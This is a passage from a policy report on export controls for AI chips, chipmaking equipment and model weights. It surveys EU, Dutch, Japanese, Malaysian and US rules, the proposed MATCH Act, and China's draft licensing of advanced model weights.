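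A note at the start of the electronics category also limits the control. If a chip is specially designed for other equipment, its status generally depends on the status of that equipment. A powerful processor designed specifically for a car could therefore be exempt if the car is not on the list. A chip designed for an AI server would not be exempt this way, because AI servers have their own entry.

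The EU's computer category has no entry for model weights. It controls technology for developing, producing or using the listed computers, but a model's weights are not information about how to build or operate a computer. Open-weight models would be outside the list anyway, because the EU exempts software and technology "in the public domain".

A European licence requirement also works differently from an American one. The list entry specifies no target country, so a sale of H100s to Brazil needs authorisation just as a sale to China does. National authorities decide the applications, and the list sets no presumption of approval or denial.

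### Why the EU list counts for 27 states

The EU used to add items to its list only after the international regimes had agreed on them. Hogan Lovells report that Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar list since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They say at least seven EU members responded with national lists: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Those lists differed in wording and coverage, so an exporter could need a licence in one member state but not another.

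In May 2025 all 27 EU governments told the Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items, and the Commission relied on this to add the items to the common list. It adopted the regulation on 8 September, the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 15 November. Before the update, CSIS wrote that the EU lacked the power to require controls on semiconductor technology. The 500 series suggests that the EU can require them if every member agrees first.

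Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003 applies directly in every member state, including those that have no chip industry and had never written a national control list. By the strictest count of confirmed entries, it raised the number of states with a performance-based control on AI chips from one to 28 in a single day. It seems to have extended controls on AI chips further than the national lists had. Germany's list, for example, includes etching machines, quantum computers and chips that work near absolute zero, but no AI accelerators, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). The Commission has since issued a correction (Publications Office of the EU, *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*), so exporters have to read the two texts together.

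The EU should count as one jurisdiction in a tally of independent policies, because its members share one control list set by one decision, and goods generally move between them without a licence. Each member has its own licensing authority and customs service, so the EU should count as 27 when the question is how many countries a smuggler could ship from without breaking local law.

### Chipmaking equipment beyond the Wassenaar lists

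The Wassenaar lists already cover extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. They do not cover many of the older machines that can still produce advanced chips. The difference comes from a formula for the smallest feature a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and K is a constant that reflects how well the factory uses the machine. A machine needs a licence if the result is 45 nanometres or less. ASML's immersion machines, which shine light through a film of water, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. The older entry sets K at 0.35, which gives

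0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

and leaves the machine free of control. The 500 series sets K at 0.25:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The same machine is now within the limit. The EU control covers only the more precise models, because a machine must also align each new layer with the previous one to within 1.5 nanometres to be controlled.

The Netherlands, where ASML is based, had acted on its own by then. It introduced a licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment in June 2023, under EU members' power to add national controls for public security, and began enforcing it that September. Japan placed licence requirements on 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law and began enforcing them in July 2023. Both governments had announced their plans in March, and Chinese buyers used the delay before enforcement to stockpile. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis in which China's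 imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan.

The 500 series also covers machines for etching, growing silicon layers and depositing metals such as cobalt and tungsten, as well as the masks and protective films used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. In response, EU members have begun to shorten their national lists. The Dutch government changed its measures on 24 November 2025, effective from the date of the EU update. Finland reports that the EU list has replaced all of its own entries except three and part of a fourth.

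The United States, the EU and Japan therefore pass this test. The Netherlands passes both under its own order and as an EU member, but it should count only once.

### Permits for chips in transit

Export controls can miss goods that only pass through a country. These goods may be in transit, which normally means they stay on the same ship or aircraft, or in transhipment, which means they are transferred to another one. Both matter for AI chips because a shipment can go through several ports between a Taiwanese factory and its final buyer.

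The United States has the broadest rules because they also cover re-exports. According to CSIS, no US ally has a meaningful equivalent to the foreign direct product rule. Once an H100 has been legally exported from Germany to Singapore, EU law generally no longer applies to it, but the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still do.

EU members can stop some goods in transit. The Netherlands, for example, may prohibit the transit of foreign dual-use goods that could be intended for weapons of mass destruction, even if they are not on the control list. This power lets officials intervene in suspicious cases but does not require every carrier of AI chips to apply for a permit. Luxembourg exempts goods that cross its territory without a change of vehicle from its own transit controls.

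Malaysia appears to have gone further. In July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a permit. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry relied on the catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 while it considered whether to add the chips to its control list. The rule would meet this test as a notice and permit duty, but it would not be a list entry based on performance. The current legal text is unconfirmed, as is whether the ministry has since listed the chips.

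The Malaysian rule also depends on a chip's American origin. If the ministry applies the rule as announced, a Huawei chip could pass through Malaysia without a permit even if an equally fast American chip would need one. This suggests that Malaysia wanted to prevent violations of American law more than to control AI computing for its own reasons. The rule did not satisfy BIS, which in November 2026 added Malaysia to its list of countries that need licences.

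Singapore has long required permits for some goods that pass through its port. Under the Minister for Trade and Industry's *Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025* (2025), in operation since 1 December 2025, military goods need a permit for export, transhipment and transit. Commercial AI chips are not military goods, so whether they need permits depends on how the order and related regulations treat dual-use items, which is unconfirmed.

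Taiwan also requires permits for strategic high-tech goods and applies some of its rules to goods in transit. CSIS describes it as a partial exception among US allies because some of its controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole. It is unconfirmed which AI chips need a Taiwanese transit permit, and for which destinations. Singapore and Taiwan have usually modelled their dual-use lists on the EU's, so they may adopt the European threshold of 6,000 without making a separate decision about AI.

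### Catch-all powers

Almost any government with an export control system can stop a shipment of unlisted goods in some circumstances. In the EU, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. For example, officials could block a Belgian dealer from selling A100s, which are below the EU threshold and so are unlisted, to a Chinese institute that designs missiles.

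In 15 of the 27 EU members, and in two regions of Belgium, an exporter also needs a licence if it merely has grounds to suspect such a use. The other 11, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not extended the rule this way.

Nineteen members also report national measures on unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. That number overstates what they have done, because some have detailed lists but others, such as Estonia, only have the power to act if a commission decides they should. Lithuania's measure is unusually broad. It bans the export of a long list of goods, including all electronic integrated circuits and computers not already on the EU list, through its road crossings with non-EU countries. The ban therefore covers AI chips below the EU threshold, but it would not stop an owner from sending them by air.

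A catch-all power usually depends on a link to weapons or military use, so it is a weak substitute for a list entry when the concern is civilian AI. A Chinese internet company that wants to train a commercial chatbot has no documented link of that kind, so its supplier would have nothing to declare. A list entry would require the supplier to apply for a licence even without such a link.

South Korea shows that a government can also restrict chip technology without passing any of these tests. According to an industry report cited by CSIS, South Korea has often used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, even where there was no direct link to weapons. The purpose was to keep Korean firms competitive.

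### The count by jurisdiction

In the table, "yes" is based on a legal text or on CSIS's survey of export control law. "Probable" is based on a government announcement or on the commitments of Wassenaar Arrangement membership. "Unconfirmed" means that the evidence is inconclusive. The catch-all column shows whether a government has a catch-all power, and governments with only that power are in the "catch-all only" group.

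| Jurisdiction | Entry for model weights | AI chips by performance | Equipment beyond Wassenaar | Re-export or transit duty | Catch-all power | Main legal text and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, removed in November 2026 | Yes, TPP of 4,800, or less with high density | Yes | Yes | Yes | EAR, entry 3A090 of October 2022, rewritten in October 2023 |
| European Union | None in the computer category | Yes, TPP of 6,000 | Yes | Case by case | Yes | Regulation 2021/821, list in force since 15 November 2025 |
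| Netherlands | As EU | Yes, through the EU | Yes, also under its own order | Case by case | Yes | Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Order, June 2023 |
| United Kingdom | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probable | Strategic Export Control List, 16 December 2025 |
| Japan | None known | Unconfirmed | Yes, 23 types | Unconfirmed | Yes | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, controls enforced since July 2023 |
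| South Korea | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Foreign Trade Act; date of current list unconfirmed |
| Taiwan | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed for AI chips | Yes | Foreign Trade Act; date of current list unconfirmed |
| Canada | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probable | Export Control List, guide of 2025 |
| Australia | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probable | Defence and Strategic Goods List; date of current list unconfirmed |
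| Singapore | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed for AI chips | Unconfirmed | Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025, 1 December 2025 |
| Malaysia | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probable, for chips of US origin | Probable | Strategic Trade Act 2010, announcement of July 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Text and date unconfirmed |
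| India | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probable | National dual-use list; date of current list unconfirmed |
| China | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Export Control Law of 2020, dual-use regulation of October 2024 |

Two of the unconfirmed lists are recent enough to contain an AI chip entry, but their dates are weak evidence that they do, because most annual updates only copy what the international regimes have agreed. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) came out a month after the EU's update and has its own categories for electronics and computers. Global Affairs Canada published its guide in 2025, and the dual-use controls in it apply to all destinations except the United States unless an entry provides otherwise.

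The table covers 13 separate jurisdictions, counting the Netherlands as part of the EU. Between two and 13 of them control AI chips, depending on how many of the unconfirmed answers turn out to be yes. If the EU's member states are counted individually, the range is 28 to 39 governments. That choice adds 26 to the total, more than the 11 that the unconfirmed answers could add.

A firm count of the governments that have only catch-all powers is not possible. Including South Korea or India would require showing that none of the country's control lists has a relevant entry.

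### The American list of countries with equivalent controls

The nearest thing to an official count comes from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) required licences worldwide for a group of sensitive technologies. Its new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items.

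BIS decides eligibility by item as well as by country. A country that controls exports of quantum computers but not of the specified etching machines could receive the computers without an American licence, but would still need one for the machines. To qualify, a country must set technical thresholds that "substantially align" with the American ones. BIS keeps a table of eligible countries on its website and revises it as more governments adopt the controls. The current number of eligible countries is unconfirmed.

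That number would be a poor guide to AI chips anyway, because the exception doesn't cover the AI chip entries, 3A090 and 4A090. It covers 24 other entries or parts of entries, mainly for quantum computers and their components, chipmaking equipment, and additive manufacturing (3D printing in metal and other materials). It also covers the know-how for the newest transistor design, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides.

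A country could therefore be on the American table because it controls quantum computers, even if it has no control on AI chips, and copying the American chip thresholds exactly would not earn a country a place. The EU comes close to the second case. Its entry for quantum computers, 4A506, corresponds to 4A906 in the American group, but its entry for AI chips corresponds to an American control that the exception leaves out.

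The table may also miss countries with little reason to seek a place on it. BIS already presumes that it will approve licences for these items to Country Group A:1, a list of close partners, so equivalent controls would mainly save those countries paperwork. It presumes denial for D:1 and D:5 countries and reviews the rest case by case. The exception is still useful evidence about method, because the American government decided which partners had "equivalent" controls by comparing technical thresholds item by item and did not produce a single list of countries with good export controls.

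### What share of states is that?

The share of jurisdictions with controls depends on which total is used. The United Nations has 193 member states, and the Wassenaar Arrangement has 42, including every EU member except Cyprus. If the EU counts as one jurisdiction among those with controls, it has to count as one in the total too, which reduces the total to 167 for the United Nations and 17 for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

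| Confirmed controls | EU as one | EU as 27 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, share of all states | 2 of 167 (1.2%) | 28 of 193 (14.5%) |
| AI chips, share of Wassenaar members | 2 of 17 (11.8%) | 27 of 42 (64.3%) |
| Chipmaking equipment, share of all states | 3 of 167 (1.8%) | 29 of 193 (15.0%) |
| Chipmaking equipment, share of Wassenaar members | 3 of 17 (17.6%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |

The same evidence can therefore support the claim that almost no countries control AI chips (1.2 per cent) or that most of the relevant ones do (64.3 per cent). Both figures are correct but can mislead. Counting all states is too broad, because most have no advanced chips to export. Wassenaar membership better indicates which governments have a working export control system, but it omits Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and China, which all matter to the AI chip trade.

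The most useful comparison would be with states that host advanced AI computing, since someone could re-export chips from them or rent the chips out there. No official list of these states exists. Researchers at the University of Oxford put the number at about 32 in 2025. That number is unconfirmed for 2026 and has probably grown. The share of hosts with a confirmed control on AI chips also depends on how many are EU members. If ten were, 11 of the 32 hosts would have a control, or 34 per cent. If 15 were, the share would be 50 per cent. If the EU counted as one host, the share would be about a tenth in either case.

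## Why have US allies not adopted the same controls?

US allies have not adopted the same controls mainly because they do not want to go as far. They can already control chips and chipmaking equipment under their own laws, and several have done so since 2023. But they have been unwilling to refuse sales to China as a whole, or to stop their companies from maintaining machines already in Chinese factories. Most also lack some of the legal powers for such measures. Weak enforcement does not explain why the rules differ, though it may let controlled goods escape. In 2026 the dispute centred on the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would apply American rules to foreign equipment makers if their governments did not adopt equivalent ones.

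### What allied law allows

In early 2025 CSIS compared the export control powers of the United States with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The table combines its findings with later changes.

| American tool | Nearest allied power in early 2025 | Known change since |
|---|---|---|
| Listing items that the international bodies have not agreed on | Available under national laws | The EU added AI chips and more equipment to its common list in November 2025 |
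| Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent | None |
| Entity List | None in the EU, which has to use sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list in June 2025 |
| Advanced chip controls covering all of China | None, with Taiwan a partial exception | None; the Dutch government restated in May 2026 that its policy is country-neutral |
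| Controls on services for advanced chipmaking | Service controls only for weapons of mass destruction | None |

Japan's list of restricted end users contains only organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. In early 2025 no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States has, though Taiwan's additions that June narrowed the difference. The gap in legal powers predates the American chip rules. In January 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association told the US government, in *SIA Response to RFI on U.S. EU Export Control Cooperation* (2022), that no US partner could create general controls on unlisted items for reasons unrelated to weapons proliferation.

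These gaps limit what an ally can do quickly. The Dutch government can list a type of lithography machine and refuse a licence for it, but it has no ready way to stop an unlisted spare part from reaching a Chinese chipmaker that has no known link to weapons. Parliaments can create new powers, however, and China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to create its own. So if allied governments still lack a tool four years after the United States began using it, that is partly their choice.

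### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot fill the gap

The allies' control systems grew out of international agreements, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any addition to its control lists. Members can normally agree on additions only once a year, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances.

Even without Russia, the Wassenaar Arrangement would not suit American chip policy. Its founding document states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so members could agree to control AI chips in general but not to deny them to China. Its control lists are also only politically binding. As the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains, each member implements them through its own laws and licensing system.

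According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and any decision to do so would have to be unanimous, so Russia could block its own removal. Trying to remove it might also drive away other members. Governments could set up a new body instead, but Wolf and Weinstein, two American export control specialists, warn that this could take many years. Many countries also rely on the Wassenaar lists in their domestic law.

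### How "Wassenaar minus one" works

The allies have therefore begun to act without Russia while staying in the arrangement. Like-minded governments each use their own laws to adopt similar controls on items that the full membership has not agreed to list. In 2024, governments including France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and Japan did this for quantum computers and some semiconductor technology.

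The United States rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls with a licence exception, but the exception does not cover AI chips. By late 2024, CSIS counted 11 eligible countries: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia.

This method is faster than Wassenaar, since most of the group acted within eight months. But no treaty binds the participants, so each decides what to list and how readily to grant licences. Differences between national lists also created a loophole inside the EU. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, pointed out that a company could freely move goods from a member state that controlled them to one that did not, then export them from there.

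The EU closed much of that loophole with its common list of 2025, but the update did not give the EU an Entity List or jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. The "Wassenaar minus one" approach gets more governments to list the same items, but European allies remain wary of any version that names China as the target.

### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls of 2023

When the October 2022 controls took effect, a US official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Netherlands and Japan mattered most because their companies make chipmaking machines that China could buy instead of American ones, as well as some that no American company makes.

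The three governments reportedly made a deal in early 2023. In a letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the cabinet wrote that national and international security required wider controls on chipmaking equipment, and that it would propose them internationally while taking the necessary steps at home and in the EU. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), the minister informed parliament of the planned measures on 8 March.

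Japan also announced its plans that month. Its controls started in July, nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls in September, eleven months after.

During this delay, China's equipment imports rose 72 per cent, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. The figures cover all chipmaking equipment, including machines that never needed a licence, so some of the increase may have been ordinary growth. But the timing and the large share of Dutch and Japanese machines make stockpiling the most likely explanation for much of it.

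Even in force, the two sets of controls were weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, gave the Senate three reasons in February 2023:

- The deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who support advanced chipmaking in China.
- Neither country would impose end-user controls like those of the Entity List.
- Neither would have specific controls on exports that help China to make its own chipmaking equipment.

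Licensing policies also differed. US officials generally presumed they would deny licences to export controlled chips to China, while Reuters reported that Japan would not presume denial for its equipment.

The Dutch government has since extended its controls twice, to more lithography machines in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* explains that the changes kept the Dutch government, rather than the American one, in charge of ASML's licence applications. That gives a government a reason to copy American rules even if it dislikes them. China still accounted for about half of ASML's sales, or €2.79 billion, in the third quarter of 2024, a year after the first Dutch controls.

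The Netherlands and Japan imposed their 2023 controls under laws they already had, which is good evidence that legal powers were not the main obstacle. CSIS leaves open whether the two governments hesitated because they lacked political will or because the United States had coordinated poorly with them. These explanations are hard to separate because the United States first imposed its controls alone and then secured a deal with the Dutch and Japanese.

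### Moving production to a subsidiary

An export control can fail even when a government enforces it well, because a company may be able to make the item somewhere else. In July 2019 Japan tightened its export policy towards South Korea, removing it from a list of trusted trade partners. Japanese companies then needed individual licences to send fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals to South Korea.

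Japanese companies responded by moving production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a 2023 World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. This was legal because the chemicals no longer left Japan, and Japan had no foreign direct product rule to cover goods made abroad with Japanese technology. South Korean customers could still get the chemicals they needed.

An equipment maker would find it much harder than a chemical company to move production to a foreign subsidiary. A lithography machine depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers and on engineers with years of experience. A government can also require a licence to export the production know-how. The concern is greater for parts and materials, which a subsidiary can learn to make sooner.

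### Do allies lack the capacity to enforce stricter rules?

There is little public evidence on why US allies have not adopted the same controls. Wolf and Weinstein urge allied countries to set standards for the legal powers and resources that an export control agency needs, which suggests they consider some agencies too weak. CSIS states in its article on Wassenaar that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. Those figures combine willingness with capacity, and most of the 150 are not US allies with a chip industry.

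The United States has enforcement problems too. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 41 to 3 for a bill to station more export control officers abroad and 39 to 5 for one to modernise BIS's computer systems (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). A shortage of staff probably isn't what stops the Netherlands or Japan from adopting the same controls, since the United States adopted the strictest rules with an agency that Congress considers underequipped.

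Enforcement capacity also matters less for chipmaking machines than for chips. ASML has few customers in China, and its machines need regular support from the manufacturer, so Dutch officials can learn where they are. AI chips are small and can pass through several resellers, so an ally that adopted the American chip rules in full would have much more enforcement work.

### What the allies object to

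The most immediate objection is lost sales. China accounted for between 29 and 33 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, depending on the source, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. The technology news article *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a complete ban on servicing machines in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent.

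American supporters of stricter rules answer that American companies already bear such losses. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even if the same machine would now be barred from sale. This is a fair complaint about Tokyo Electron, which competes with American companies in several kinds of equipment. It applies less to ASML, because no American company makes advanced lithography machines.

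Dassen also argued that further restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. But Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make its own chips without these foreign machines and probably won't be able to for years. Both could be right, because a ban can make China work harder to replace foreign machines well before it succeeds.

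A ban on servicing chipmaking machines could affect China sooner than a ban on selling them. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new machines would take time to affect them. Without maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise reports that experts expect China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running (CNAS 2026).

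Allies also fear Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said "China won't just swallow this" about the growing Dutch alignment with the United States, and Beijing has since issued a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. The United States can promise to treat its own companies and allied ones equally, but it cannot protect a Dutch company's business in China.

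The Dutch government's main objection is to American jurisdiction over Dutch exports. In written answers to parliament in May 2026, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma wrote that every country is responsible for its own export control law (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). He added that under EU rules Dutch policy is country-neutral, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban.

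Country-neutral rules constrain the Netherlands less than this suggests. Officials judge each application on its merits, so they can approve a machine for South Korea and refuse the same model to a Chinese factory. The Dutch government could therefore restrict China much more severely without changing its list, if it could justify each refusal on security grounds, but it rejects a commitment to refuse by default.

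Finally, critics accuse the United States of inconsistency, because it asks ASML to give up sales to China while it lets Nvidia sell H200s there. The Trump administration could argue that Chinese companies will remain dependent on American suppliers if they can buy American chips but not the machines to make their own. That argument is unlikely to persuade the Dutch, because the policy lets Nvidia earn revenue in China while ASML loses sales there. Some supporters of the MATCH Act are more consistent. Mast, for example, has also introduced a bill to let Congress block advanced chip sales to China.

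### The MATCH Act

Members of the House introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act on 2 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). A Senate version followed later that month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8.

The bill would require US officials to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China does not produce in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The officials would then ask the governments of other countries that make such equipment to adopt equivalent controls. The table gives the schedule in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text the committee worked from. The committee adopted a further amendment,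 so the approved version may differ in places.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Identify the equipment and the Chinese factories to control |
| 120 days | Report to Congress on talks with allies |
| 240 days | Certify that all allied suppliers have equivalent controls, or name those that do not |
| Up to 300 days | The same, if the commerce secretary uses a single 60-day extension |

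If any ally's controls fell short, the commerce secretary would have to apply US controls to its equipment. The bill would allow this for any machine that has any controlled American content or contains chips presumably designed or made with US technology. Almost every chip fits that description, so the bill would cover almost every machine. The secretary could also restrict American components that foreign machines need, or remove existing exemptions for allied countries. BIS would write to the heads of the foreign companies to explain the rules and the penalties.

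The bill would require a licence for key equipment for any site in China, with a presumption of denial. It would also require a licence for servicing, which it defines to include remote software updates, training and advice on solving faults. It would cover immersion lithography in general, while the Netherlands requires licences only for certain models. Existing factories in China whose owners are headquartered elsewhere would be exempt.

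An ally could end the US controls on its exports by adopting its own controls. US officials would then monitor its licensing decisions, and would have to reimpose the US controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own. The Netherlands would keep its licensing system, but US officials would judge whether it was refusing licences often enough.

The bill also has a commercial purpose. It prohibits any extension for allies that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. Supporters describe this as a level playing field. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, saying that American equipment restrictions are stronger than those of close allies. He added that China easily uses front companies to get around rules aimed at named buyers.

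The deadlines could give Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment, as they did in 2023. If the House version became law on 1 January 2027, the new controls might not apply to allied equipment until late August, or late October with the extension. To obtain the extension, the secretary would have to describe concrete steps to prevent stockpiling, but the bill sets no such condition for the first 240 days. The Senate version has a shorter initial period of 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90.

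ChinaTalk says the act would make the controls nearly permanent, because a president acting alone could no longer withdraw them. That would partly address the allies' complaint about American reversals, since they could expect the policy to outlast one administration. But the House text expires after five years.

### The latest allied positions

The Dutch government has openly campaigned against the bill. Sjoerdsma met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress in Washington to object to it, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. In June, Sjoerdsma told parliament that EU law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but would not say whether the government might use them (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026).

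By late November 2026 the MATCH Act had not become law, and its sponsors were trying to add it to the annual defence bill. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government's focus was "on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). A spokeswoman for Ricketts said the same day that she expected the defence bill to include the act.

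Japan's official position on the act, which would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, is unconfirmed. Its earlier conduct suggests that it will add items to its control list but prefers to decide licences itself. In April 2024 its trade ministry described the international framework as "at a turning point" and proposed stronger catch-all controls, along with possible cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. That September, Japan extended its controls on semiconductors and quantum computers.

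South Korea's position is also unconfirmed, but the United States has already used similar pressure on it. Since December 2024, American rules have restricted shipments of South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to China, even from South Korea itself. CSIS expected that South Korea might obtain an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls. The MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned factories would benefit South Korean companies by protecting their existing plants in China.

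## Which AI-related exports does China control?

China restricts exports of several AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms and speech technology, as well as rare earths that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. In October 2026 it proposed requiring licences for the weights of its most advanced models. That proposal was not yet law on 4 December, but exporters already have to register transfers of the technologies it lists. China has suspended its most far-reaching rare-earth rules until 10 January 2027. It has also used powers outside export control law to undo Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus and to keep Chinese companies from buying American chips.

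### Two licensing systems and a set of blacklists

China has separate licensing systems for dual-use items and for technology in general. The dual-use system is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulations of October 2024. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) cites both in its annual list of items that need licences, *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025).

Most entries on China's dual-use export control list cover materials and equipment, but a new one for legged robots also covers AI software. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for systems that collect data and train models specifically for these robots, according to HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標* (2026). The robots also need a licence if they meet any of several criteria, such as a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour. The Ministry of Commerce justifies the controls by saying that armies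 can use these robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

MOFCOM also keeps two lists of foreign organisations. Chinese exporters may not send any dual-use item to an organisation on the control list, and foreigners may not pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin to it. Exports to organisations on the watch list face stricter licensing. In January 2026 the ministry banned dual-use exports to any user who would help strengthen Japan's military. In February it put 40 Japanese organisations on the two lists, according to *中国出口管制快讯* by 蒋 and 熊 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun.

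The second licensing system is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and is legally separate from the dual-use regime. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new entries restricted exports of technology that recommends content based on data analysis, as TikTok's feed does, along with speech synthesis and voice interfaces. They gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok that included its recommendation system. Whether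 later revisions changed their wording is unconfirmed.

### The proposed entry for model weights

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them for AI. The proposal would prohibit exports of six AI technologies and restrict exports of 17 others. The prohibited group includes certain tools that write malicious code and adapt it to avoid detection, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data. The restricted group includes some designs for AI and memory chips, software that coordinates more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation technology for Chinese and minority languages that exceeds set performance levels.

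Model weights would also be in the restricted group, together with source code, architecture and training methods. A model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned American entry.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or use.

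The second test matters most for now. In October no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Many Chinese developers save computing power with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. A common estimate is

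training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. One of the four, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which its name indicates that 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be

6 × (95 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (30 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>

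which is about a sixth of the threshold. With all its parameters active, the same model would have needed about 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A test based only on training operations would therefore miss some of China's largest models. Developers could still avoid the parameter test by building a model just below 2 trillion.

The third test is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and published rankings often disagree.

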